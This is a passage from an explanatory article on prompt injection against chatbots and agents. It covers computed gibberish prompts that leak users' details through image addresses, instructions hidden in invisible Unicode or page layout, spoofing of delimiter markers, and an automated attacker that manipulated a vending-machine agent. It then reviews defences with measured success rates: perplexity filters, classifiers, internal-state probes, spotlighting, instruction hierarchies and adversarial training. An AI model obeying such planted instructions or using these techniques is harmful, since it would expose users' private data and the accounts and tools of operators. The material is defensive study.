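Fu and colleagues measured how unreadable the prompts were using perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Ordinary prose scores below 10 on the model they used. The plain-English prompt for personal details scored 110, probably because it includes pieces of a web address, while the LeChat prompt scored 7,489 and ChatGLM's prompt B scored 14,120. These scores confirm that the text is strange, but perplexity doesn't measure what a person would guess about its purpose, and the researchers did not ask anyone.

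Fu and colleagues tested only prompts sent as the user's own message. The same prompt on a web page would reach the model behind a tool marker, surrounded by the rest of the page, so the 100 per cent result on LeChat doesn't show how well the prompt would work as an indirect injection.

The figures are also two years old, and the chatbots no longer run the same models. Mistral stopped LeChat from loading external images in September 2024, so the same reply would no longer send anything. Hofer and colleagues' transfer tests are more recent, but their injections had a different goal and came from a Qwen model. Neither study shows how often a prompt computed today on a model closely related to a current chatbot's would succeed.

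A modern chatbot can still leak private details through web addresses, even without gibberish text. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude that became public in July 2026. A website showed Claude, but not ordinary visitors, a page of links that supposedly led to user profiles in alphabetical order. The links Claude opened revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the attacker. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's web tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

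## Screening text before the model reads it

An operator who can't rely on people to notice planted text can have software check the text before the model reads it. The check that takes the least compute deletes invisible characters. A perplexity filter takes more because it runs a language model over the text to look for gibberish. A trained classifier looks for planted instructions, but building one requires thousands of labelled examples. Any of these can miss an attack or spoil harmless text, and whether it is practical to leave one switched on depends largely on how often it spoils harmless text.

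### Cleaning out what people can't see

Graves recommends deleting Unicode Tags and suspicious runs of zero-width characters before the text reaches the model, to keep it from decoding instructions hidden in them. This takes a few lines of ordinary code and adds no noticeable delay. If an attacker wrote the whole instruction in Tags, this step removes all of it.

A filter that deleted every invisible character would damage ordinary messages. Zero-width joiners combine emoji of a man, a woman and a girl into one family emoji, which would split into three without them. Several Indian scripts use joiners to select the right form of a letter. Persian spelling needs the zero-width non-joiner, which is also one of the two characters in Graves's binary code. Even Tag characters have a legitimate use, since the Scottish flag emoji is a black flag followed by a few of them.

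Graves therefore suggests targeting the patterns that hidden codes use, not whole classes of characters. Ordinary spelling rarely needs more than one joiner at a time, while the binary code uses eight zero-width characters in a row for each letter. Unicode also lists the characters that a variation selector can follow. A filter that deleted selectors everywhere else would remove the long invisible strings that Gao and colleagues computed. An attacker could still scatter permitted characters through a Persian text, but would need a lot of text to hide a short instruction.

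Text hidden by layout needs a different kind of cleaning. The software renders the page as a browser would and passes on only the text that appears. In Saxton's test with the fake council page, this would have removed the undisplayed block and the one-pixel element, and a check on colour contrast would have removed the white text. But legitimate pages hide text too. If the library puts its holiday opening hours in a panel that unfolds on a click, the chatbot will no longer find them. A strict contrast rule will also delete pale grey footnotes.

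Operators tend to hear about damage from cleaning because users complain about broken words or missing answers, but nobody complains about a missed attack. Operators can learn more by logging the deletions, since a two-line email that loses 400 invisible characters is worth investigating even after cleaning. Cleaning doesn't remove visible text, so the gibberish that Alice pasted into LeChat would have passed through almost unchanged.

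### Perplexity filters

A text's perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts it, depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gives to its n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + … + log pₙ])

If a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.61 and 2.30. These average 1.50, so the text's perplexity is exp(1.50), or about 4.5. The model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time.

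Fu and colleagues scored their prompts with Llama 3.1 70B:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | below 10 |
| Hand-written attack prompts | 110 to 616 |
| Unreadable text prompts | 1,905 to 56,927 |

A perplexity cut-off of 1,000 would have blocked every unreadable text prompt in the paper and passed every hand-written one. But these scores are for the prompts alone. Suppose Alice pastes a 60-token prompt with a perplexity of 7,489 below a 400-token cover letter with a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is a geometric average over all 460 tokens, so the whole message scores only about 20, well below the cut-off.

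A windowed filter avoids this by cutting the text into blocks of, say, 15 tokens and judging the text by its worst block. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions on jailbreaks computed with Zou and colleagues' method. Both caught every jailbreak but also flagged about one in ten harmless user queries. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter scored only the text an attacker could control, such as a retrieved email. It worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable tokens.

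Harmless text can score high because perplexity measures only how predictable a text is. Computer code contains invented names and long identifiers that are hard to predict. A message that switches from English to Tamil is hard to predict at the switch, and so is the rest of it if the model was trained on little Tamil. In a short text, one typing error can be enough to raise the score sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the small model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. Scores from different models are not comparable, so an operator can't reuse a cut-off set for another model. Computed prompts can also be harmless, like those that Melamed and colleagues made to replace ordinary questions. Fu and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt perplexity filters.

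They also point out that a prompt can have low perplexity and still hide its purpose from people. An attack in plain English can pass a perplexity filter without any disguise. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluently worded jailbreaks, using five different thresholds. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 of the jailbreaks succeeded. The café owner's request to mention the lemon cake would also pass.

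Some attacks are computed by a search that keeps the text fluent, so they fall between gibberish and plain English. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 jailbreaks with computed endings, most of them from methods that aim for fluency. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them from a multilingual collection, chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks. No single perplexity cut-off separated the two groups on any of six models. Because they chose the harmless prompts to produce this overlap, the result shows that such prompts exist but not that they are common.

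Their own detector follows the model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads. It compares each value with what is typical for the system prompt and keeps a running total of the excess:

new total = max(0, old total + excess)

The total soon falls back to zero after one odd word, but a long computed passage keeps raising it until it crosses the alarm level. On Llama 2 7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.88, meaning a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 88 per cent of the time. Perplexity over the whole text had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. About 80 per cent of the alarms came inside the computed passage, so a reviewer would know where to look.

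A perplexity filter wrongly blocks some groups of users more often than others. The overall share of blocked messages may look acceptable even if most Tamil speakers or programmers can't get a question past the filter, so an operator should count blocked messages by language and type of content.

### Trained classifiers

Developers usually make a classifier by training a small language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot's software blocks or sets aside any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

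Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly, doesn't show how many harmless texts it flags by mistake. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), 66 per cent of the test prompts were attacks, so a rule that called everything an attack would have been 66 per cent accurate. A published classifier from the company deepset was 73 per cent accurate. It caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Another classifier, ProtectAI v2, was 93.6 per cent accurate on the same test.

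ProtectAI v2 did far worse when Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tried it on the text that an agent's tools return. Liu tested 15 classifiers on AgentDojo's simulated tasks and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Running the correct tool calls for each task without any model produced outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted instructions and ran the calls again. A third test used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. These are six of the results:

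| Classifier | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
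| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The first two columns use each classifier's default threshold. The last three use a threshold at which the classifier flags 1 per cent of the harmless text in that test.

False alarms add up because an agent reads several outputs per task, about 3.5 on average here, and a single alarm stops the task. ProtectAI v2 flagged three outputs in ten, which blocked seven tasks in ten. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard, for example, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. An operator could not have predicted this by testing on ordinary prose, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails.

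PIGuard came first on BIPIA and nearly last on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, though not the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench tool outputs, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52 per cent of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 56 per cent of the outputs containing the other nine. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text in the same form as its training examples, and that having seen an attack's wording doesn't help much. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, since its training data contained planted instructions in documents and tool responses but none of the test attacks that Liu searched for.

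The form of the text also affects false alarms. When Liu stripped the formatting code from harmless software documentation, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent. A classifier that did well in Liu's test may still be unusable on longer documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on CVs, papers, emails and code. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5 per cent of the attacks but flagged between 41 and 95 per cent of the harmless documents, depending on the document type. Of the other detectors, two flagged every harmless document and two missed every attack.

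Many false alarms come from harmless text that gives instructions to a person. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that the older Prompt Guard flagged 69 per cent of harmless retrieved text, such as documentation and how-to guides. A line telling the reader to hold down the reset button looks much like a planted command if the classifier isn't given the user's question.

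A screening model may miss an attack without being uncertain about it. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, a commercial decision model called Jev, and GPT-5.5 as a judge on 47,611 texts. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the models caught between 0.9 and 12.5 per cent of the attacks. The larger Prompt Guard gave the texts it missed, on average, about a 1 per cent probability of being attacks, so sending only the uncertain cases to a second model would not have helped much. To miss fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, both Prompt Guard models and Jev would have had to send on more than nine in ten texts. Three quarters of the texts came from BIPIA, on which Prompt Guard 2 also did badly in Liu's test, so these results are probably worse than an operator would see with other attacks.

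The best recent results come from a detector trained on real web pages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. For most of the collection, they kept injections found on live sites and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy. Each page has a copy without the injection, so a detector can't succeed just by learning which topics attackers prefer. They trained a small model, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of these pairs and compared it with much larger models on others. These are the results for pages in HTML, with the detection rates calculated from the published accuracy:

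| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

When the pages were in Markdown, BrowseSafe-Guard caught 94 per cent of attacks and flagged 7.4 per cent of harmless pages. Training on the same collection gave it an advantage, and Liu's results suggest that it would do less well on other text, such as a company's invoices.

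Chen and colleagues also had models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74 per cent of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked only to look for one. A separate check can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the chatbot.

All these detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks, and an attacker who can test against the classifier will evade it more often. Most of the attacks were also readable, and the rates for planted English instructions don't show that a classifier would catch an unreadable prompt like the one for LeChat. A perplexity filter is the more obvious screen for such a prompt.

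### Detectors that read the model's internal state

A classifier takes only the text as input, but an operator who runs an open-weight model, or the maker of a closed one, can also examine the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that developers fit to those numbers to give attacks a high score. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. Anthropic uses such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) note in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*.

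Kale and Vishwanath found a flaw in the usual test of probes, which had seemed almost perfect in earlier studies. The test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so a formula that used only position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. When Kale and Vishwanath gave standard probes the same moment with the injection removed, the probes typically still flagged 80 per cent of cases. They also flagged 98 per cent of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

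Adding such harmless cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17 and 11 per cent. To estimate the delay from alarms, Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1 per cent of tool outputs carry an attack and that every alarm triggers a slower check lasting one second. At the default threshold, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of every million outputs, which would take 88 hours to check, while the retrained probe would flag 74,000, which would take 21 hours. With a stricter threshold, the retrained probe still caught 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, but only 82 per cent in applications outside its training data.

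Internal-state detectors also differ in what they respond to. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five of them on two open-weight models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. They then separated the attacks that the model had obeyed from those it had not. These are the results for two of the detectors:

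| Detector | Model | AUROC, obeyed attacks | AUROC, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield | Gemma 4 26B | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma 4 26B | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield is a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present. It did best on attacks that would have failed anyway, perhaps because the model represents a blatant attack clearly but does not follow it. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction just before it answers, which is closer to the harm an operator wants to prevent. A single AUROC over all attacks does not show whether a detector does better on attacks that succeed or on attacks that fail.

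Since Attention Tracker measures an attack's effect on the model, not its wording, it might also work on gibberish, but Gupta and Tembey don't report a separate test of that. They adapted the detectors to a single prompt format and included attacks they had strengthened until they worked, so the exact scores may not carry over to a real product.

### Ten attacks in a million messages

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, ten of which contain an attack. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless messages would catch nine or ten attacks a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

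- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

Fewer than one in a thousand flagged messages is an attack. If the chatbot refuses every flagged message, it blocks 10,000 harmless messages a day to stop nine or ten attacks. If a person spends one minute checking each flagged message, the checks take about 167 hours a day.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a perfect one would catch only one more attack every two days on average. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in twelve would be real. The rate of attacks matters just as much. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on eight pages in a million, which is close to the example's rate of ten in a million. Kale and Vishwanath assume 1 per cent, which is closer to an estimate for CVs. At that rate, the classifier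 in the example would raise about 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so it would be far more useful to a recruitment system than to a general chatbot.

To build their collection, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a deployed classifier had flagged or that matched certain word patterns. Three large models then judged the pages, and only 5.3 per cent received enough votes to count as injections. The first stage was meant to catch as much as possible, so this figure isn't the error rate of a finished filter.

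A screen with many false alarms can still be useful if each alarm has only a minor consequence, such as triggering a slower check instead of a refusal. In Lan and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard 2 took about 45 milliseconds per text and GPT-5.5 about 3.9 seconds. In the invented example, only one message in a hundred would wait for the slower model. Screening first is also much cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at $0.18 per thousand pages and that of the large models at $19 or more. At those prices, screening a million pages with the small detector and sending 10,000 of them to the cheapest large model would cost about $370, compared with $19,000 for sending them all.

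When a first screen decides which prompts a second model checks, the second model does not check any attack that the first screen missed. The first screen also saves few checks if it flags most prompts. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their uncertainty detector to decide which prompts a larger safety model should check, it avoided only 17 to 22 per cent of the checks.

Another simple option is for the chatbot to answer the flagged message without loading images or opening web addresses for that reply. A Tamil speaker whose question has a high perplexity would still get an answer, but a gibberish prompt could no longer leak someone's phone number through an image.

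Before choosing a classifier, an operator can count its false alarms on the chatbot's own harmless traffic, without needing any attacks. In Liu's tests, the classifiers that raised the most false alarms in one simulation generally did so in the other, but detection rates in one simulation poorly predicted those in the other.

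## Training the model to ignore planted instructions

A planted instruction that gets past the screening software does no harm if the model ignores it. An operator can make that more likely without changing the model by setting a stranger's text apart from the rest of the input. Developers can also train the model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task.

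### Marking the stranger's text

Researchers at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The method alters untrusted text to make its origin obvious to the model without changing its meaning. There are three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Marking adds a special character throughout the text, for instance between all the words. Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode. In each version, the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

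If the library's chatbot used delimiting, the café's web page would reach the model between two markers. A café owner who guessed the closing marker could type it just before the request to mention the lemon cake, making the request seem to come from outside the page. Marking prevents this because the software adds the marking character to everything the owner wrote. Encoding separates the page from the visitor's question even more clearly, but a small model may decode the page badly and get the opening hours wrong.

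Spotlighting involves no training. It relies on the model's existing ability to follow the system prompt, so an operator who rents a closed model can use it too. In its inventors' tests, it significantly reduced the attack success rate across several tasks and models. David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, also lists marking among the techniques that make injection harder, and says even wrapping outside text in XML tags (labels in angle brackets) can help.

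Marking might also disable a gibberish prompt even if the model didn't use the marks to identify where the text came from. Cherepanova and Zou found that these computed prompts are fragile, and inserting a character throughout the text changes the sequence of tokens. But an attacker who knew which character the operator used could compute a prompt with that character already in place.

### Ranking instructions by source

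*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine instead of restricting some. The model treats all instructions as equally authoritative, so a stranger's text can make it use private data and tools. OpenAI ranked instructions by source and trained the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

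OpenAI generated artificial conversations containing such conflicts and used them to train GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The model first learned to imitate good answers, then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gives higher rewards for the kind of answer people prefer. OpenAI's hierarchy had three levels. The 2026 paper proposes five, with larger penalties for more serious violations, so the model receives a larger penalty when a tool output overrides the platform's safety rules than when two low levels conflict.

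Training data that nobody designed for the purpose also teaches models to rank sources. Much of this data consists of conversations with role markers, in which the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a cycle in which models learn this habit and then generate conversations that teach it to later models. As a result, models give more weight to system and user messages than to tool output, even without special software around them.

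The ranking has become very reliable in OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model resisted 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override the system prompt or the developer's instructions.

However, ranking instructions only helps when they conflict, and a planted instruction may not conflict with anything. The library uses its system prompt to ask for brief answers, the visitor asks when the café opens, and the café owner's request for a few words about cake is compatible with both. To ignore that request, the model also needs a rule that instructions in a web page don't count at all.

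### A separate place for data

*StruQ* (2024) builds that rule into the format of the input. The application sends the instruction and the data separately, and a program called the front end puts each in its own part of a fixed structure. This looks like the interface Willison hoped for in 2022, when he compared prompt injection with SQL injection. But the two parts still reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

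Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that carries out requests. StruQ changes some of the examples used at this stage so that the data contains an instruction of its own, and the answer the model must imitate does not follow it. An example might pair a request for a café's opening hours with a page that also contains an instruction to write a poem, and the right answer would give only the hours.

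The StruQ paper reports that its models were secure against a wide range of injections written by people, including people who knew about the defence, and remained almost as useful. For attacks found by a computer search, such as the prompts for LeChat and ChatGLM, it claims only that StruQ improves security.

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced imitation, which teaches a model only what to write, with preference optimisation. This method trains the model on pairs of answers, one to produce and one to avoid. The answer to avoid is the one that obeys the planted instruction.

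*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives a recipe for producing the pairs automatically:

1. Take an ordinary training example that consists of an instruction and some data.
2. Take a second example and plant its instruction and data at a random position in the first example's data.
3. Have the original, untrained model answer the first example without the planted text. This is the good answer.
4. Have it answer the second example on its own. This is the bad answer.
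5. Train the model to prefer the good answer whenever it sees the combined text.

The training uses a loss called direct preference optimisation:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after reading the combined text, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and cuts the probability of the bad answer to a tenth of its starting value, the loss falls to 0.05 with β set to 1. The comparison with the frozen copy discourages changes unrelated to the planted instruction.

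The planted text is put at a random position in the document because, if it always came at the end, the model might just learn to ignore the end of every document. The model also writes the good answers itself, since training on answers from a person or a different model would also teach it to imitate that writer's style. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that these two choices significantly improve the balance between security and usefulness. The trained model runs as fast as the original.

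These planted instructions are ordinary requests in readable language, so training on them may not help against computed gibberish. A model that learns to treat nothing in the data part as an instruction should ignore a computed prompt too, but one that learns to recognise sentences that look like commands in the wrong place may still follow it. StruQ's partial success against computed attacks suggests that its models learned some of both.

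An operator needs access to a model's parameters to use either method. A company that runs Mistral-Nemo on its own servers has that access, but a library that rents a closed model depends on the training the model's maker has done.

### Training against an automated attacker

A fixed set of planted instructions covers only the attacks someone anticipated, so the large laboratories train their models against programs that keep generating new attacks.

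Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections that tried to obtain sensitive information in realistic situations. It then fine-tuned Gemini to answer the user's original request when it encountered these injections. SecurityWeek reported results for one attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which generates many planted texts, tries them on the model and refines only the promising ones. In an email task, its success rate fell from 99.8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole decrease.

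OpenAI trains its attacker models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and gradually does more of what earns a reward. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes such an attacker for its browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger version, which used about as much computing power as some of the company's biggest training runs after a model's initial training.

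GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each scenario, it controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. It sent an attack, saw how the defender responded and tried again. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could score well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

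After this training, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run. It successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated version, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

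OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered a kind of attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning. It succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss in the model's other abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

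GPT-Red is a language model that writes its attacks, while the program behind the LeChat prompt swapped tokens regardless of meaning. OpenAI reports no separate results for gibberish. GPT-Red may have found some unreadable attacks, since its reward depends only on success, but it gets no extra reward for them.

### How often attacks still succeed

By September 2026, 0.21 per cent of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own test, compared with 3.77 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction by a factor of 18. These figures are averages over single attempts and come from GPT-Red's automated attacks. Astra's training used the same approach.

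The security company Gray Swan tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions earlier in the year. The attacks were designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's improvement against Gray Swan's attacks was thus about threefold, far less than in OpenAI's own test. The number of attempts explains only a little of the difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply a success rate per attempt of about 2.1 per cent against Sol and 0.6 per cent against Astra, which is still less than a fourfold improvement. The most likely explanation is that a model improves most against the kind of attacker it trained with.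 The outside test is therefore a better guide to how a chatbot will cope with strangers.

The rates also differ between models from the same maker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (October 2026) gives OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Sol, equivalent to a success rate of 2.87 per cent. If OpenAI used the same test, that is nearly 14 times the rate for Astra.

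For Anthropic's models, the clearest published comparison between settings is for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. VentureBeat reported these results from the system card:

| What the model was doing | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming in a restricted environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
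| Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |

The model was the same in every row. Its task and the number of attempts allowed affected the attacker's success more than the safeguards did. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every case. They did in only 78.6 per cent of cases, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others.

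Later Claude models have done better in some tests. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had an attack success rate of 0.41 per cent in programming tasks, against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The attacker adapted its attacks to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.6's rate of zero probably came from different tests, so it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 is safer than these models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

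Both companies released newer models in November 2026. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. An operator who uses one of these models should look for that model's rates. The Gemini figures above date from 2025 and don't cover Gemini 4.

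None of these rates were measured on a model from Mistral or Zhipu, so they don't show how safe the chatbots that succeeded LeChat and ChatGLM are. An operator who builds on one of those companies' models needs to find or measure rates for that model, with the same details of setting, attempts and safeguards.

### When the user pastes the prompt

OpenAI tests its models against indirect injections and against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's or developer's instructions. Alice's case fits neither category, because she wasn't trying to override anything and the stranger's text arrived in her own message. A success rate for either kind of attack doesn't show how often a prompt like hers would work.

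Training a model to rank instructions by source may even make this attack easier. *When Context Gets Root* points out that this training gives text more influence once it carries a privileged label. Alice's message was correctly labeled as the user's. If nothing in the system prompt forbade images from outside servers, a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have had no reason to refuse.

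The chat window could detect that Alice had pasted the text and mark it as written by a stranger. But users paste both material for the chatbot to work on, like Alice's cover letter, and instructions for it to carry out, like the prompt. Treating both as data would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the chatbot from following any harmless prompt that a user copies from a prompt-sharing site.

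An operator can get some help from the ranking by adding a rule to the system prompt. If the rule forbids the model to put personal details in an image's address, Alice's prompt conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and the model should reject that part of it. Astra's 99.99 per cent then becomes more relevant, though it doesn't specifically cover unreadable prompts. But the operator has to anticipate the attack. A rule about images wouldn't cover a web tool, and a ban on personal details in any web address would stop the chatbot from opening a booking page with the user's dates filled in.

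Without such a rule, the model has to judge whether the action fits the user's request. It would have to recognise that sending someone's phone number to an unknown server has nothing to do with improving a cover letter. It doesn't need to understand the gibberish for this, because the address it is writing is readable. But models may not use this ability. Those in Chen and colleagues' tests could usually recognise the injections they had followed.

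OpenAI trains its models to take care over actions with serious consequences. It also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists the cases in which they must ask the user first, such as certain messages and purchases. The company tested this with simulated office software. The tasks had unclear instructions and confusing permissions, but it was always possible to complete them safely. These are the shares of runs with two kinds of harmful outcome:

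| Model | Confirmation policy | Data sent where it should not go | Unauthorised transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 14.1% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Astra was much more careful than Sol even without the policy. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions for both models but made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data. A purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask, while a leak can be part of an ordinary step, such as sharing a file with the wrong person. The tasks tested the models' judgement in confusing situations, and OpenAI made them difficult on purpose, so the rates don't predict how often a pasted prompt would succeed.

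An image like Alice's is harder to recognise than either, because the model only writes a line of text and the harm occurs when the chat window loads the image. To recognise the harm, the model has to take into account what the software will do with its output.

If the chatbot did stop to ask, Alice would see in plain English that the gibberish was an instruction to send her name and phone number to a server she had never heard of. She might still approve the request without reading it, since alerts did little for most participants in Li and colleagues' experiment.

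### Whether training can ever be enough

David C argues that detection, marking and training all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do.

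His argument rests on how language models work. He presents no success rates and claims only "a good chance" that a complete fix will never come. The argument gives good reason to doubt any guarantee, but doesn't set a limit on how rare successful attacks can become.

Training teaches a model to distinguish between instructions and data, but not reliably. Ye and colleagues found that role markers had some effect on a model's internal activity, but the style of the text had a much greater effect.

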